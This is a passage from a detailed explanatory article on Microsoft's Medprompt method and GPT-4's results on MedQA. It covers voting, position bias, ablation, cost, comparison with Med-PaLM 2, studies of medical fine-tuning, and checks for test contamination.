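The pectoralis minor wins by three votes to two. Counting the letters would have produced a tie between A and B, which is meaningless because each letter stood for different muscles in different rounds. The published algorithm does not explicitly include the step of translating letters back into options, but the vote cannot work without it. The algorithm also has no rule for ties, such as two votes each for two muscles and one for a third. Anyone reimplementing the method needs to add one, for example choosing whichever of the tied options GPT-4 picked first.

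Voting corrects occasional slips, but it helps only when the model tends toward the right answer. Suppose GPT-4 chooses the correct answer, the pectoralis minor, 60% of the time and the anterior scalene 40% of the time, and each round is independent. The majority of five answers will then be correct about 68% of the time. If a consistent misunderstanding reverses those percentages, the majority will be correct only about 32% of the time.

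In this form, the method also requires a fixed list of answer options. For open-ended answers, Nori and colleagues suggested choosing the reply whose embedding is closest to those of the other replies, but they did not test this.

### Why the order of the options matters

A language model can show position bias, favoring an option because of its letter or its place in the list. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured this bias by moving the correct answer to the same letter in every question of MMLU, the general test that supplies six of the MultiMedQA sets. GPT-3.5 scored 67.2% with the original order, 74.2% when the answer was always C, and 60.9% when it was always D. LLaMA-30B, an open model, scored 68.2% when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D.

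Zheng and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. GPT-3.5's bias hardly changed when they attached the letters to the options in a scrambled order, but most of it disappeared when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. The letters were therefore the main cause, at least in that model. The effect of position varied a lot between models. Telling GPT-3.5 to treat the options fairly did not help, and asking it to reason step by step helped only slightly.

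GPT-4 was also sensitive to the order of the options, though less so than its predecessors. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) looked for the best and worst order for each question. On high school chemistry, GPT-4 scored 71.9% with the original order, 90.1% with the most helpful orders and 48.3% with the least helpful. Finding these orders requires knowing the answers, so ordinary shuffling would change the score far less. Still, many of GPT-4's answers depended on the order. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka concluded that this happens mainly when the model is unsure which of two or three options is best, and its bias toward certain positions then determines its choice.

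The runner's question shows why voting without shuffling would not solve this. Suppose GPT-4 rates the pectoralis minor and the anterior scalene about equally likely, and tends to pick C in such cases. In the original order, C is the pectoralis minor, so all five votes might go to the right muscle by luck. If the exam had listed the anterior scalene third, all five might go to the wrong one. With shuffling, the preference for C benefits different muscles in different rounds, so GPT-4's medical knowledge has more influence on the result. Nori and colleagues also expected shuffling to make the five explanations more varied, which makes a vote more useful.

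There is a more exact way to cancel the bias. For each option, Zheng and colleagues averaged the probability that the model gave it across several orders:

P(option) = (1/N) × [P₁(its letter in order 1) + … + P_N(its letter in order N)]

Four answer options can appear in 24 orders, but rotating them one place at a time puts every option under each letter exactly once in only four. Medprompt shuffles the options randomly, which does not guarantee this balance. In five random orders, for example, there is a 24% chance that the correct option never appears as C. Medprompt also counts whole votes instead of averaging probabilities, so a narrow preference counts as much as a firm one.

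Bayarri-Planas and colleagues measured the effect of shuffling with their 8-billion-parameter model, before adding any retrieved examples. On MedQA, shuffling raised the score by only 0.2 points with five votes but by 3.5 points with 20.

Position bias has since become less of a problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test of moving every correct answer to the same letter. When asked to think step by step, DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 1.5 points between its best and worst letters, and GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6. Models trained to reason at length showed almost no bias. But worked examples in the prompt can bring some of the bias back. GPT-5.2's gap rose to 8.1 points when the prompt included five examples.

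### How many calls does it take?

Medprompt makes five calls to GPT-4 for each test question, plus a cheap one to the embedding model, compared with 44 calls for Med-PaLM 2's ensemble refinement. Nori and colleagues described this as a difference of an order of magnitude, and the exact ratio is 8.8. Their figure leaves out the preparation phase, in which GPT-4 has to work through the training questions. For MedQA, the totals are as follows, assuming one call for each training question:

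| | Ensemble refinement | Medprompt |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per test question | 44 | 5 |
| Calls for all 1,273 test questions | 56,012 | 6,365 |
| Calls to prepare examples | 0 | 10,178 |
| Total | 56,012 | 16,543 |

On this count, Medprompt used about 13 calls per test question, and ensemble refinement used a little over three times as many, rather than almost nine times. If GPT-4 worked through each training question with the answer choices in five different orders, Medprompt's total would be 57,255 calls, slightly more than for ensemble refinement. However, the preparation happens only once, so a hospital or company that asked another 100,000 questions could reuse the stored examples, and the average would fall back toward five calls per question.

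The number of calls is only a rough guide to cost. Calls differ in length, and the 33 refinement calls are especially long because each includes all 11 drafts. Med-PaLM 2 also required fine-tuning, which the number of calls doesn't include.

Nori and colleagues chose five examples and five votes as a compromise between accuracy and cost. Using 20 examples and 11 votes raised GPT-4's MedQA score from 90.2% to 90.6%, or about five more correct answers, but required more than twice as many calls and much longer prompts. Bayarri-Planas and colleagues similarly found that the first five votes raised their smaller model's accuracy by around 3.5 points, while further votes added little and used more energy.

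Microsoft later applied the method to all 57 subjects of MMLU. According to *promptbase*, the company's public collection of prompting scripts, GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five votes and 89.56% with 20. The team gained about half a point more with a version called Medprompt+, which adds ten prompts for answers without written reasoning. GPT-4 first classifies each question by whether it needs a "scratch-pad". Votes based on written reasoning count double if it does and half if it doesn't.

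## Where did the gain in accuracy come from?

GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA with a plain five-shot prompt in March 2023 and 90.2% with Medprompt in November, a gain of 8.8 points. Better prompting probably accounts for about six of those points. The rest seems to come from the model, because the Microsoft team ran Medprompt on a newer version of GPT-4 than it had tested in March. Within Medprompt, chains of thought added the most and the search for similar examples added the least.

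### Adding the components one at a time

To measure what each component contributed, Nori and colleagues ran an ablation study, which compares versions of a system that differ in one part. They began with the question alone and added the components one at a time. Microsoft published the scores when it announced the method. The last column here converts them into numbers of questions.

| Prompt | MedQA score | Gain | Correct answers out of 1,273 |
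|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (zero-shot) | 81.7% | – | 1,040 |
| Plus five random examples | 83.9% | +2.2 | 1,068 |
| Plus chains of thought | 87.3% | +3.4 | 1,111 |
| Similar examples instead of random ones | 88.4% | +1.1 | 1,125 |
| Plus five votes with shuffled options | 90.2% | +1.8 | 1,148 |

In the text of their paper, Nori and colleagues credit the shuffled vote with 2.2 points instead of 1.8. They probably took the larger figure from the version with 20 examples and 11 votes, which scored 90.6%, or 2.2 points above 88.4%. If so, some of the 2.2 points may come from the 15 extra examples.

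GPT-4 overtook Med-PaLM 2's score of 86.5% once the examples in its prompt included chains of thought. It scored 87.3% while answering each question only once, but that lead of about ten questions is too small to establish which system was better. Choosing examples similar to each question and taking a vote across several answers widened the lead to 47 questions.

The similarity search added only about 14 correct answers, which could be luck. Suppose the two kinds of examples led to different results on 100 questions, and the similar examples did better on 57 of them, a net gain of 14. If both kinds were equally good, the similar examples would still do better on at least 57 about one time in ten. The gain from chains of thought, about 43 questions, is much harder to explain by chance.

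### Why the order of adding matters

Nori and colleagues chose the order in which to add the components based on how complex each one was, and warned that the order affects the results. In a hypothetical example, chains of thought add 3 points alone, a vote adds 1 point alone, and the two together add 6. The vote adds more when combined with the reasoning because five written arguments vary more than five single-letter answers. A researcher who adds the reasoning first would credit each component with 3 points, while one who adds the vote first would credit the vote with 1 point and the reasoning with 5.

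Google's results with Flan-PaLM were an extreme case. Chains of thought alone did not improve accuracy, so the whole gain appeared to come from the vote. But the vote depended on the varied reasoning in those chains of thought.

A fairer method is to calculate each component's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the component's average gain across every order in which the components can be added. In the invented example, the value is (3 + 5) / 2 = 4 points for the reasoning and (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 points for the vote.

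A full calculation would require testing all 12 workable combinations of Medprompt's components: no examples, random examples or similar examples, each with or without reasoning and with or without a vote. The ablation covers five of them. Nori and colleagues left the full calculation to future work and asked readers to treat their figures as approximations.

How much each component contributes also depends on the model. *Small Model Syndrome*, a paper submitted to a 2026 conference, reports testing the same components on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model's best MedQA score, 64.03%, came from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and contained no examples. Adding examples, whether or not they were similar to the question, consistently lowered the score. The ablation's ranking of the components for GPT-4 may therefore not hold for other models.

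### GPT-4's explanations and the experts'

In a separate test, Nori and colleagues compared GPT-4's explanations with explanations experts had written for Med-PaLM 2's prompts. Both prompts used a fixed set of five examples, and GPT-4 answered each question once, without a vote. It scored 83.8% with the experts' explanations and 86.9% with its own, a difference of about 40 questions.

In the ablation, GPT-4 scored 83.9% with five random examples and no explanations. The experts' explanations therefore seem to have added nothing, and chains of thought in the prompt helped only when GPT-4 had written them. This comparison is rough, because the example questions were fixed in one test and random in the other.

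Nori and colleagues suggested that accuracy may have improved because GPT-4's explanations suit its own strengths and limitations better than the experts' do, or because the experts' explanations contain assumptions that do not hold for other questions.

Length could also explain the difference, since GPT-4's explanations were longer. A model tends to imitate the examples in its prompt, so a one-sentence explanation like the expert's on the runner's ribs may lead it to reason in one sentence too. If so, longer explanations from experts might have worked just as well, but the comparison did not control for length.

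This helps to explain why the same team had found no benefit from chains of thought in March. Nori and colleagues used two prompts for each question then. The first told GPT-4 to think step by step, and the second gave it back its reasoning and asked for the letter of its answer. Neither contained an example of good reasoning. The team noted that results could vary with the exact prompt and that a different structure might work better, and Medprompt's examples later provided one. But the March experiment also used a different set of questions, the official sample exam, and probably a different version of GPT-4, so the examples may not fully explain the difference.

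The March test of expert-chosen examples is easier to reconcile with the later results. It changed which solved questions appeared in the prompt, and GPT-4 still answered with a single letter. The score rose slightly on four-option MedQA but fell slightly, to 78.2%, on the five-option version. Medprompt's similarity search also changed the choice of questions, with a similarly small effect. For GPT-4, then, the choice of example questions mattered much less than the explanations that came with them.

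### Was it the same GPT-4?

The Medprompt paper calls its model simply "GPT-4", but Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) later wrote in *From Medprompt to o1* that the original Medprompt had run on GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4 Turbo on November 6, 2023, according to The Decoder's early news report *OpenAI GPT-4 Turbo*. The Medprompt paper came out about three weeks later.

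The 81.4% score came from the GPT-4 of March 2023, so the 8.8-point gain reflects both a new prompt and a new model. Confusingly, Nori and colleagues list the 81.4% under the heading "GPT-4-Turbo" in the main table of their 2024 paper, but attribute it in a footnote to the original release of GPT-4.

To isolate the effect of prompting, one needs GPT-4 Turbo's score with a plain prompt. The ablation probably contains it. Nori and colleagues described the baselines in their ablation as results from the March study, but the numbers do not match:

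| Prompt | March study | Ablation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 78.9% | 81.7% | 2.8 |
| Five random examples | 81.4% | 83.9% | 2.5 |

Both scores are higher in the ablation, and by similar amounts, as one would expect if the team had repeated the tests on a somewhat better model. A cost chart in Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* (2024) supports this reading, because it shows GPT-4 Turbo at the same steps as the ablation: zero-shot prompt, examples, reasoning, similar examples and full Medprompt. But a change in the wording of the prompts could also have raised both scores.

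If the ablation did use GPT-4 Turbo throughout, prompting raised its score from 83.9% to 90.2%. That accounts for 6.3 of the 8.8 points gained, or about 70%, and the change of model accounts for the other 2.5. In 2024, Nori and colleagues described Medprompt as reducing errors by nearly 50%. That is correct relative to a zero-shot prompt, as the error rate fell from 18.3% to 9.8%. Relative to a prompt with five plain examples, on what was probably the same model, errors fell by 39%.

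Other evidence suggests that the change of model mattered less. OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) that the May 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 78.2% on MedQA with a zero-shot prompt and 81% with five examples, about the same as the original GPT-4. If the November version was no better, prompting would explain the entire gain. GPT-4 Turbo also did no better in an early coding test described by The Decoder, where it solved 84 of 122 tasks and the March version of GPT-4 solved 86.

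But OpenAI tested a later version of GPT-4 Turbo, and scores from different laboratories are hard to compare. For GPT-4o, the next model in the series, OpenAI reported a zero-shot score of 89.4% on MedQA, while the Microsoft team reported 84.4%. That five-point gap is larger than the difference at issue here.

Nori and colleagues reported that Medprompt beat zero-shot prompting by an average of 7.1 points across all nine medical question sets. Using the zero-shot scores from March, the average gain would be 7.9 points, so the team must have used a different baseline in November, about 0.8 points higher on average. If the new model raised the baseline, it helped much less on the other sets than on MedQA, and prompting accounts for about 90% of the 7.9-point gain.

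Two further comparisons come from the 2024 paper. Nori and colleagues compiled 275 questions from Japan's national medical licensing exam of February 2024 and listed GPT-4 Turbo's scores with five examples and with Medprompt. They also tested GPT-4o on MedQA with both kinds of prompt. The table sets these beside the two estimates for MedQA in 2023:

| Test | Model | Plain examples | Medprompt | Gain |
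|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | March GPT-4, then GPT-4 Turbo | 81.4% | 90.2% | 8.8 |
| MedQA | Probably GPT-4 Turbo for both | 83.9% | 90.2% | 6.3 |
| Japanese exam | GPT-4 Turbo | 87.3% | 92.7% | 5.4 |
| MedQA | GPT-4o | About 88% | About 92% | About 4 |

Medprompt raised accuracy by roughly four to six points over plain examples on the same model. The gain was smallest for GPT-4o, which also had the fewest errors to correct.

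With five plain examples, the new model was still 2.6 points behind Med-PaLM 2, so it needed better prompting to overtake it. Medprompt might have beaten Med-PaLM 2 even on the old model. Adding Medprompt's 6.3-point gain to the old model's March score gives 87.7%, about 15 questions ahead, although the gain might have been different on that model. The prompting was therefore probably decisive, and the newer model increased the lead.

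### How much can a vote correct?

Before the vote, GPT-4 answered about 88% of the questions correctly. If it answered each question five times and its errors were independent, like separate rolls of a die, the vote would be almost perfect. The majority is right when five, four or three of the answers are right:

0.88⁵ + 5 × 0.88⁴ × 0.12 + 10 × 0.88³ × 0.12² = 0.528 + 0.360 + 0.098 = 0.986

The vote raised GPT-4's score from 88.4% to 90.2%, reducing the number of questions it got wrong from about 148 to 125. If its errors had been independent, the vote would have raised the score to 98.6% and left about 18 wrong.

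The errors were far from independent because the same model produced all five answers, with the same five examples in the prompt. Some questions may also have had the wrong official answer, which voting cannot correct. Nori and colleagues noted that Google researchers had found some labeling errors in MedQA.

A simple model with invented numbers comes close to the real result. Suppose GPT-4 always answers 80 of every 100 questions correctly and always gets 8 wrong. On the other 12, its answer varies between attempts and is right 70% of the time. A single attempt would score 80 + 12 × 0.70 = 88.4 on average. A majority vote of five attempts would be right on 84% of those 12 questions, for a score of 80 + 12 × 0.84, or about 90. More votes could never raise the score above 92, because GPT-4 would still get the same 8 questions wrong every time.

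The 1.8-point gain also reflects both voting and shuffling the answer options, which the ablation did not test separately. If GPT-4 behaved like the smaller model that Bayarri-Planas and colleagues tested, shuffling added very little, and most of the gain came from asking each question several times.

The vote was expensive for what it added, roughly quadrupling the cost to gain about 23 correct answers. On Microsoft's cost chart, which uses prices from October 2024, running GPT-4 Turbo on all 1,273 questions cost around $5 with a zero-shot prompt, around $50 with similar examples and chains of thought, and about $200 with the full Medprompt, which adds the vote.

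### Results outside medicine

Despite its name, Medprompt contains no instructions specific to medicine. Nori and colleagues tested the finished method on eight other sets of exam questions. Six came from MMLU and covered electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, accounting, law and psychology. The other two contained practice questions for the US licensing exam for registered nurses, so they were not entirely outside medicine.

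On these eight sets, Medprompt beat zero-shot prompting by an average of 7.3 points, compared with 7.1 points on the nine medical sets. The similar gains suggest that Medprompt mostly helped GPT-4 use knowledge it already had, since a method that worked mainly by supplying medical facts should have helped more in medicine. The gains may also reflect a better technique for answering multiple-choice questions, since all eight sets use that format.

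Microsoft soon applied the method to MMLU, a much broader benchmark. In December 2023, Google introduced Gemini Ultra, its most capable general model at the time, and highlighted its record score of 90.04% on the full MMLU. About a week later, Microsoft reported 90.10% for GPT-4 with Medprompt+, the extended version of the method. Without the extension, GPT-4 would have scored below Gemini Ultra. The whole project, including prompt design, took the team only a couple of days.

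GPT-4 beat Gemini Ultra on MMLU by six questions in every 10,000, and the ranking depended on the prompts. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks*, Google had used a more complex prompting method than usual, and Gemini Ultra scored below GPT-4 when both were given the standard five examples. The Decoder concluded that the two models were about equal and that such small differences were unlikely to matter in practice.

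Microsoft also compared the models on six other tests, mostly with simple prompts, and GPT-4 led on all of them. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 68.4% with a zero-shot prompt and without Medprompt, against 53.2% for Gemini Ultra. The MMLU record relied on Medprompt+, which used GPT-4's confidence in each answer. OpenAI's public service did not provide those confidence values at the time, so outside users could not yet reproduce the record.

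## Was it a fair contest between generalist and specialist?

GPT-4 with Medprompt beat Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA by more than chance can explain. This doesn't show that medical training is useless, because the two systems also had different underlying models and prompts, and both used the same 10,178 practice questions. Later studies tested medical training more directly by comparing medical models with the general models they started from. In most of them, further training on medical text alone did little to raise exam scores, while training on exam questions often raised them.

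### The same prompt for both models

With five solved examples and no written reasoning, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% on MedQA. GPT-4 answered about 22 more questions correctly, scoring 81.4%, but with slightly different examples. It scored 82.3% with the examples chosen by Google's clinicians, which is probably the closest match to Google's test.

With five plain examples in its prompt, GPT-4 was almost level with Med-PaLM 2 across all nine multiple-choice sets. GPT-4 led on five sets and Med-PaLM 2 on four, but Med-PaLM 2 had the higher average, 84.1% against 83.7%.

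Med-PaLM 2's record therefore depended on prompting as well as on medical training. Its MedQA score rose at each step as Google's prompting grew more elaborate:

| Prompting | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five plain examples | 79.7% | 81.4% |
| Examples with explanations by Google's experts | 83.7% (vote over 11 answers) | 83.8% (single answer) |
| Each team's full method | 85.4% (ensemble refinement) | 90.2% (Medprompt) |

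Prompting added 5.7 points to Med-PaLM 2's score. Medprompt added about 6.3 to GPT-4's, after allowing for the newer version of the model that Microsoft probably used in the last two rows. Elaborate prompting helped the medically trained model almost as much as the general one. The middle row is also a fairly close comparison, because Microsoft borrowed the explanations from Google's prompt. GPT-4 matched Med-PaLM 2's score with one answer per question instead of 11.

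### How much of the difference could be chance?

A score on 1,273 questions is only an estimate of how a model would do on all questions of that kind. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For GPT-4 with Medprompt, this is √(0.902 × 0.098 / 1,273) = 0.0083, or 0.83 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the usual 95% range:

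| System | MedQA score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2, five plain examples | 79.7% | 77.5% to 81.9% |
| GPT-4, five plain examples | 81.4% | 79.3% to 83.5% |
| Med-PaLM 2, best result | 86.5% | 84.6% to 88.4% |
| GPT-4, Medprompt | 90.2% | 88.6% to 91.8% |

The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For the two best results, that is √(0.83² + 0.96²) = 1.27 points, which puts GPT-4's lead at 3.7 ± 2.5 points. With the plain prompts, the lead was 1.7 ± 3.1 points, too uncertain to show that either model was better.

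This calculation assumes the two systems answered different questions, but they answered the same ones, so the uncertainty depends on how often exactly one of them was right. GPT-4 with Medprompt got about 125 questions wrong and Med-PaLM 2 about 172, but neither paper reports how many of these errors the systems shared. If they shared 62, the margin of error on the 3.7-point lead would shrink to 2.0 points. If they shared none, which is the worst case, it would grow to 2.6 points, still less than the lead.

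The margin accounts only for chance in which questions are on the test, not for changes in the prompts or randomness in a model's answers between runs.

### Two uses of the same practice questions

Google used MedQA's practice questions to adjust Med-PaLM 2's weights. GPT-4 had no special medical training, but Medprompt put solved practice questions in its prompt. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that their method "leverages the training data", but they also wrote that GPT-4's self-written reasoning "removes dependency on special human expertise and medical datasets". The second claim goes too far, because Medprompt still needed specialist data, in the form of MedQA's official answers, to select which of GPT-4's explanations to keep.

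However, GPT-4 needed very little of these data to match the specialist. With a fixed set of five questions and its own explanations, it scored 86.9%, answering each test question once. That is about five more correct answers than Med-PaLM 2's record, a statistical tie. Searching the larger collection for similar questions added only about one percentage point.

Google's results on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, also suggest that training on many practice questions did not help much. Med-PaLM 2 trained on 182,822 of these questions and scored 72.3% at best, while GPT-4 scored 72.4% with five random examples in its prompt.

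Med-PaLM 2's medical training included only two of the nine multiple-choice sets, MedQA and MedMCQA. Singhal and colleagues thought the lack of training on PubMedQA probably explained the model's low score of 75.0% on that set. A different prompt later raised the score to 81.8%, so the original prompt accounted for at least part of the low result.

### Different models underneath

Google built Med-PaLM 2 from PaLM 2, and OpenAI built GPT-4 separately. Neither company published the size of its model, and the models may have differed greatly in training data and computing power. Comparing their scores therefore cannot separate the effect of medical training from the effects of these other differences.

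Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% on MedQA, but its main results don't include PaLM 2's score before Google's medical training, so they don't show how much that training helped. If PaLM 2 had scored 70% with five plain examples, medical training would have added almost ten points, and GPT-4 would have won because it started from a much better general model. If PaLM 2 had already scored 79%, medical training would have added almost nothing.

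A complete experiment would test each general model with and without medical training, using prompts suited to each version. The 2023 results cover only PaLM 2 with medical training and GPT-4 without it. They show that medical training was not necessary for a record score, but not what it would have added to GPT-4. Nori and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning and prompting might work well together.

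### Best results and long answers

Another difference in the rules favored Google. Microsoft compared Medprompt with Med-PaLM 2's best published result on each of the nine sets. Google had used several prompting methods to get those results, while GPT-4 used Medprompt throughout. If Med-PaLM 2 had used ensemble refinement throughout, its score would have been 1.1 points lower on MedQA, 2.9 lower on professional medicine and 6.8 lower on PubMedQA. Medprompt's average lead over the nine sets would have grown from 4.1 points to 5.3.

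The Microsoft team also had some freedom, because it could look at 80% of the test questions while it developed Medprompt. It set aside the other 20% until the end as a check. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on the questions set aside and 90.6% on the others, so the team had probably not fitted the method to the questions it could see.

The contest also didn't test long answers to consumer health questions, which Google wanted Med-PaLM 2 to write well. Singhal and colleagues had doctors compare the model's answers with other doctors' answers on 1,066 such questions. The judges preferred the model's answers on eight of nine criteria. For example, they judged the model's answer to better reflect medical consensus in 72.9% of cases. The model did worse on the ninth because its answers more often included inaccurate or irrelevant material.

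Singhal and colleagues noted that the length of the answers may have influenced the judges. In a smaller sample, the median Med-PaLM 2 answer had 794 characters and the median doctor's answer had about 338. Microsoft tested Medprompt only on multiple-choice questions, so the two studies cannot show which system wrote better answers for patients.

This did not put Google at a disadvantage on MedQA itself, however, since the version that scored 86.5% had no training in long answers.

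### Medical models against their own base models

Many open medical models are built from general models that are also open, so researchers can test the two side by side. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with the general models they were built from. The medical models had 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their developers had continued training general models such as Llama 2 on medical material, mostly research papers from PubMed.

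Jeong and colleagues chose a prompt for each model separately. They tried 11 formats with 10 sets of examples and kept whichever of the 110 combinations scored best on questions outside the test set. They then drew new sets of test questions at random from the original ones 10,000 times, each time calculating the medical model's score minus the general model's. They counted a medical model as the winner only if the middle 95% of these differences were all above zero.

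With three examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. BioMistral-7B was the only medical model that won more often than it lost in both settings, with and without examples, and its scores were fairly low.

The same data can also make medical training look very effective. Without examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.4% of the comparisons. When Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt to suit only the medical model, gave the general model the same prompt, and counted any higher score as a win, the figure rose to 70.5%.

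Small details of the prompt were enough to change a result. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, reports that on one test the medical model Clinical-Camel-70B did best with asterisks around the words "Question" and "Answer", while its base model, Llama 2, did best with hash signs in front of them. Clinical-Camel won 54.5% of its exam-style comparisons and lost none when both models used the prompts chosen for Clinical-Camel, but it won none and lost 36.4% when prompts were chosen separately for each model.

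Giving every model the same prompt is therefore not always a fair test. In 2023, Google and Microsoft each looked for prompts that suited their own model, which is closer to what Jeong and colleagues recommend.

They suggested that medical training adds little because general models have already trained on much of the same material, such as PubMed papers.

But this study did not test the kind of training that Google gave Med-PaLM 2. Most of the seven models had trained further on medical papers and guidelines, whereas Med-PaLM 2 had trained on exam questions and their answers. Jeong and colleagues came closer in their extended study, where they fine-tuned each medical model and its base on the same exam questions, then tested both again. This time the medical models won 53.8% of the exam-style comparisons and tied the rest, but the average gain was only 1.6 points. On questions about real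 clinical notes, about 91% of the comparisons were ties.

In 2022, BioMedLM had beaten GPT-Neo by 12.6 points on MedQA, also after both models had trained on the same questions. The two results are not strictly comparable, because BioMedLM trained on medical text from the beginning. But the much smaller gain is what one would expect if larger general models had already learned most of what they could from medical papers for these exams. In the extended study, too, medical versions of the newer Llama 3 tended to win less often than those of Llama 2.

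### When specialist training helped

Several medical models from 2025 and 2026 did much better than their base models. Their developers trained them on exam-style questions with worked answers, often written by a larger model (a process called distillation).

| General model | Medical training | Test | Before | After | Gain in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma | MedQA | 50.7% | 64.4% | 13.7 | Google |
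| Gemma 3 4B, compressed | MedGemma | MedQA | 46.4% | 53.3% | 6.8 | Buskila |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma | MedQA | 74.9% | 87.7% | 12.8 | Google |
| Gemma 3 27B | MeditronFO | Average of four sets | – | – | 0.6 | Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues |
| Apertus 70B | MeditronFO | Average of four sets | – | – | 5.3 | Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues |
| Qwen3 14B | Fine-tuning | Average of medical sets | 74.7% | 81.0% | 6.3 | *Tug of Watts* |

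Google's MedGemma has the largest gains. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the model's training included MedQA's practice questions and about 200,000 artificial ones, with answers from a larger model. The comparison between the 27-billion-parameter version and its base model may be uneven, because Google says MedGemma's score used "test-time scaling" (extra computation for each answer) but does not say this about the base model's score.

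Much of the smaller model's gain seems specific to familiar kinds of exam. On MedXpertQA, a harder set of questions that Google left out of the training, its score rose only from 11.6% to 14.2%. The larger model improved more, from 15.7% to 25.7%, so its medical training also helped with unfamiliar questions.

An independent test found a smaller but clear benefit. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, ran compressed versions of the two smaller models on all 1,273 MedQA questions with the same prompt. MedGemma correctly answered 231 questions that Gemma missed, and Gemma correctly answered 144 that MedGemma missed. If the models were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. Adding passages from medical explanations to the prompt did not significantly help either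 model. Compression may have affected the two models differently, which could be one reason the gain was only half as large as Google's.

The effect of medical training also depends on the model being trained. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained six general models on the same 534,000 medical examples, with answers written by gpt-oss-120b, a general model from OpenAI. Three gained between 3.3 and 5.3 points on multiple-choice sets. Any changes in the other three, including Gemma 3 27B, were small enough to be due to chance. All six improved on HealthBench, which scores open-ended answers against criteria written by doctors, though longer answers accounted for part of the improvement. Four got worse on general tests, mostly because they followed instructions less reliably.

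*Medmarks* ranks models by how often they outscore others across many medical tests. Both sizes of MedGemma ranked above their base models. Baichuan-M3, a medical model with 235 billion parameters, did slightly worse than its base model on questions with checkable answers, with a win rate of 59.8% against 60.3%. But it did better on open-ended tasks, at 56.8% against 51.6%, so exam questions alone would not have shown the benefit of its medical training.

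*Tug of Watts* (2026), a comparison of accuracy and energy use, found that the larger Qwen3 models tended to gain the most from fine-tuning. But even the 14-billion-parameter version scored only 72.3% on MedQA after fine-tuning, well below what GPT-4 had scored with a plain prompt in 2023.

A better general model can also outperform one with medical training. MedGemma 1.5, the successor to the smaller MedGemma, scored 69.1% on MedQA, while the general model Qwen3 VL scored 76.8%, according to Google's own *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). On microscope images of tissue, MedGemma 1.5 did better, with 70.0% to Qwen3 VL's 41.8%, and even Google's far more capable Gemini 3 Pro scored only 59.1%. Google had trained the first MedGemma on more than 32 million tissue images from an internal collection. General models can learn a lot about medical exams from public text, but they have much less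 chance to learn from private images like these.

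## Had the model already seen the questions?

GPT-4's training data may have included some of MedQA's questions. They had been public since 2020, most came from exam-preparation websites, and OpenAI has not published the training data. Researchers call it contamination when training data includes test questions or their answers. The Microsoft team might also have overfitted its prompt, adjusting it until it suited these particular questions, though the evidence against this is fairly strong. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule out contamination, but GPT-4 also did well on questions it is unlikely to have seen, including an exam held after the version used with Medprompt was released.

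### Asking GPT-4 to finish a question

In their March 2023 study, Nori and colleagues looked for signs of memorization with a test they named MELD (memorization effects Levenshtein detector). It needs no access to the training data and has three steps:

1. Split the text of a question in half.
2. Give GPT-4 the first half, with the temperature at zero to minimize randomness, and let it continue for the length of the second half.
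3. Measure how closely the continuation matches the real second half.

The measurement uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other:

overlap = 1 − distance / largest possible distance

Suppose the real text is "right-sided rib pain" and GPT-4 writes "right-sided hip pain". Two of the 20 characters differ, so the overlap is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. The team counted 0.95 or more as a near-exact match.

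On SQuAD 2.0, a public set of reading-comprehension questions, GPT-4 reproduced the missing text with 99% overlap in 17% of cases. On the two sets of official USMLE practice questions, the overlap never reached 50%.

The SQuAD result shows that MELD can detect memorized text, but a negative result does little to prove that a model hasn't seen a question. The model could remember the answer without being able to reproduce the rest of the patient's history. Nori and colleagues wrote that MELD has "high precision but unknown recall", meaning that a match is good evidence that the model memorized a question, but nobody knows how many memorized questions the test misses.

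The March study also reports no MELD result for MedQA. In the Medprompt paper, Nori and colleagues wrote as though MELD had covered the same question sets, but they acknowledged that the test could not rule out that GPT-4 had seen the data.

### Practice exams behind a paywall

Another check is to compare GPT-4's scores on two sets of official practice questions, the self-assessments that the team had to buy and the sample questions that anyone could download. If GPT-4 relied heavily on questions it had memorized from the web, it should have done better on the free set. Its overall scores on the two were almost identical, and on questions without images, it did slightly better on the paid set (89.5% against 87.8%).

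MedQA was free too, but GPT-4 scored about five points lower on it with the same kind of prompt. The question sets may differ in difficulty, and someone who bought the self-assessments could have posted copies online. Still, the results make it unlikely that memorized public questions account for most of GPT-4's score.

### Searching the training text

Google could check for contamination more directly because it had the text used to train PaLM 2, the model underlying Med-PaLM 2. Singhal and colleagues searched this text for each test question. They counted a question as overlapping if the whole question, or at least 512 consecutive characters of it, appeared in a training document. They left out the answer options because websites may format or order them differently.

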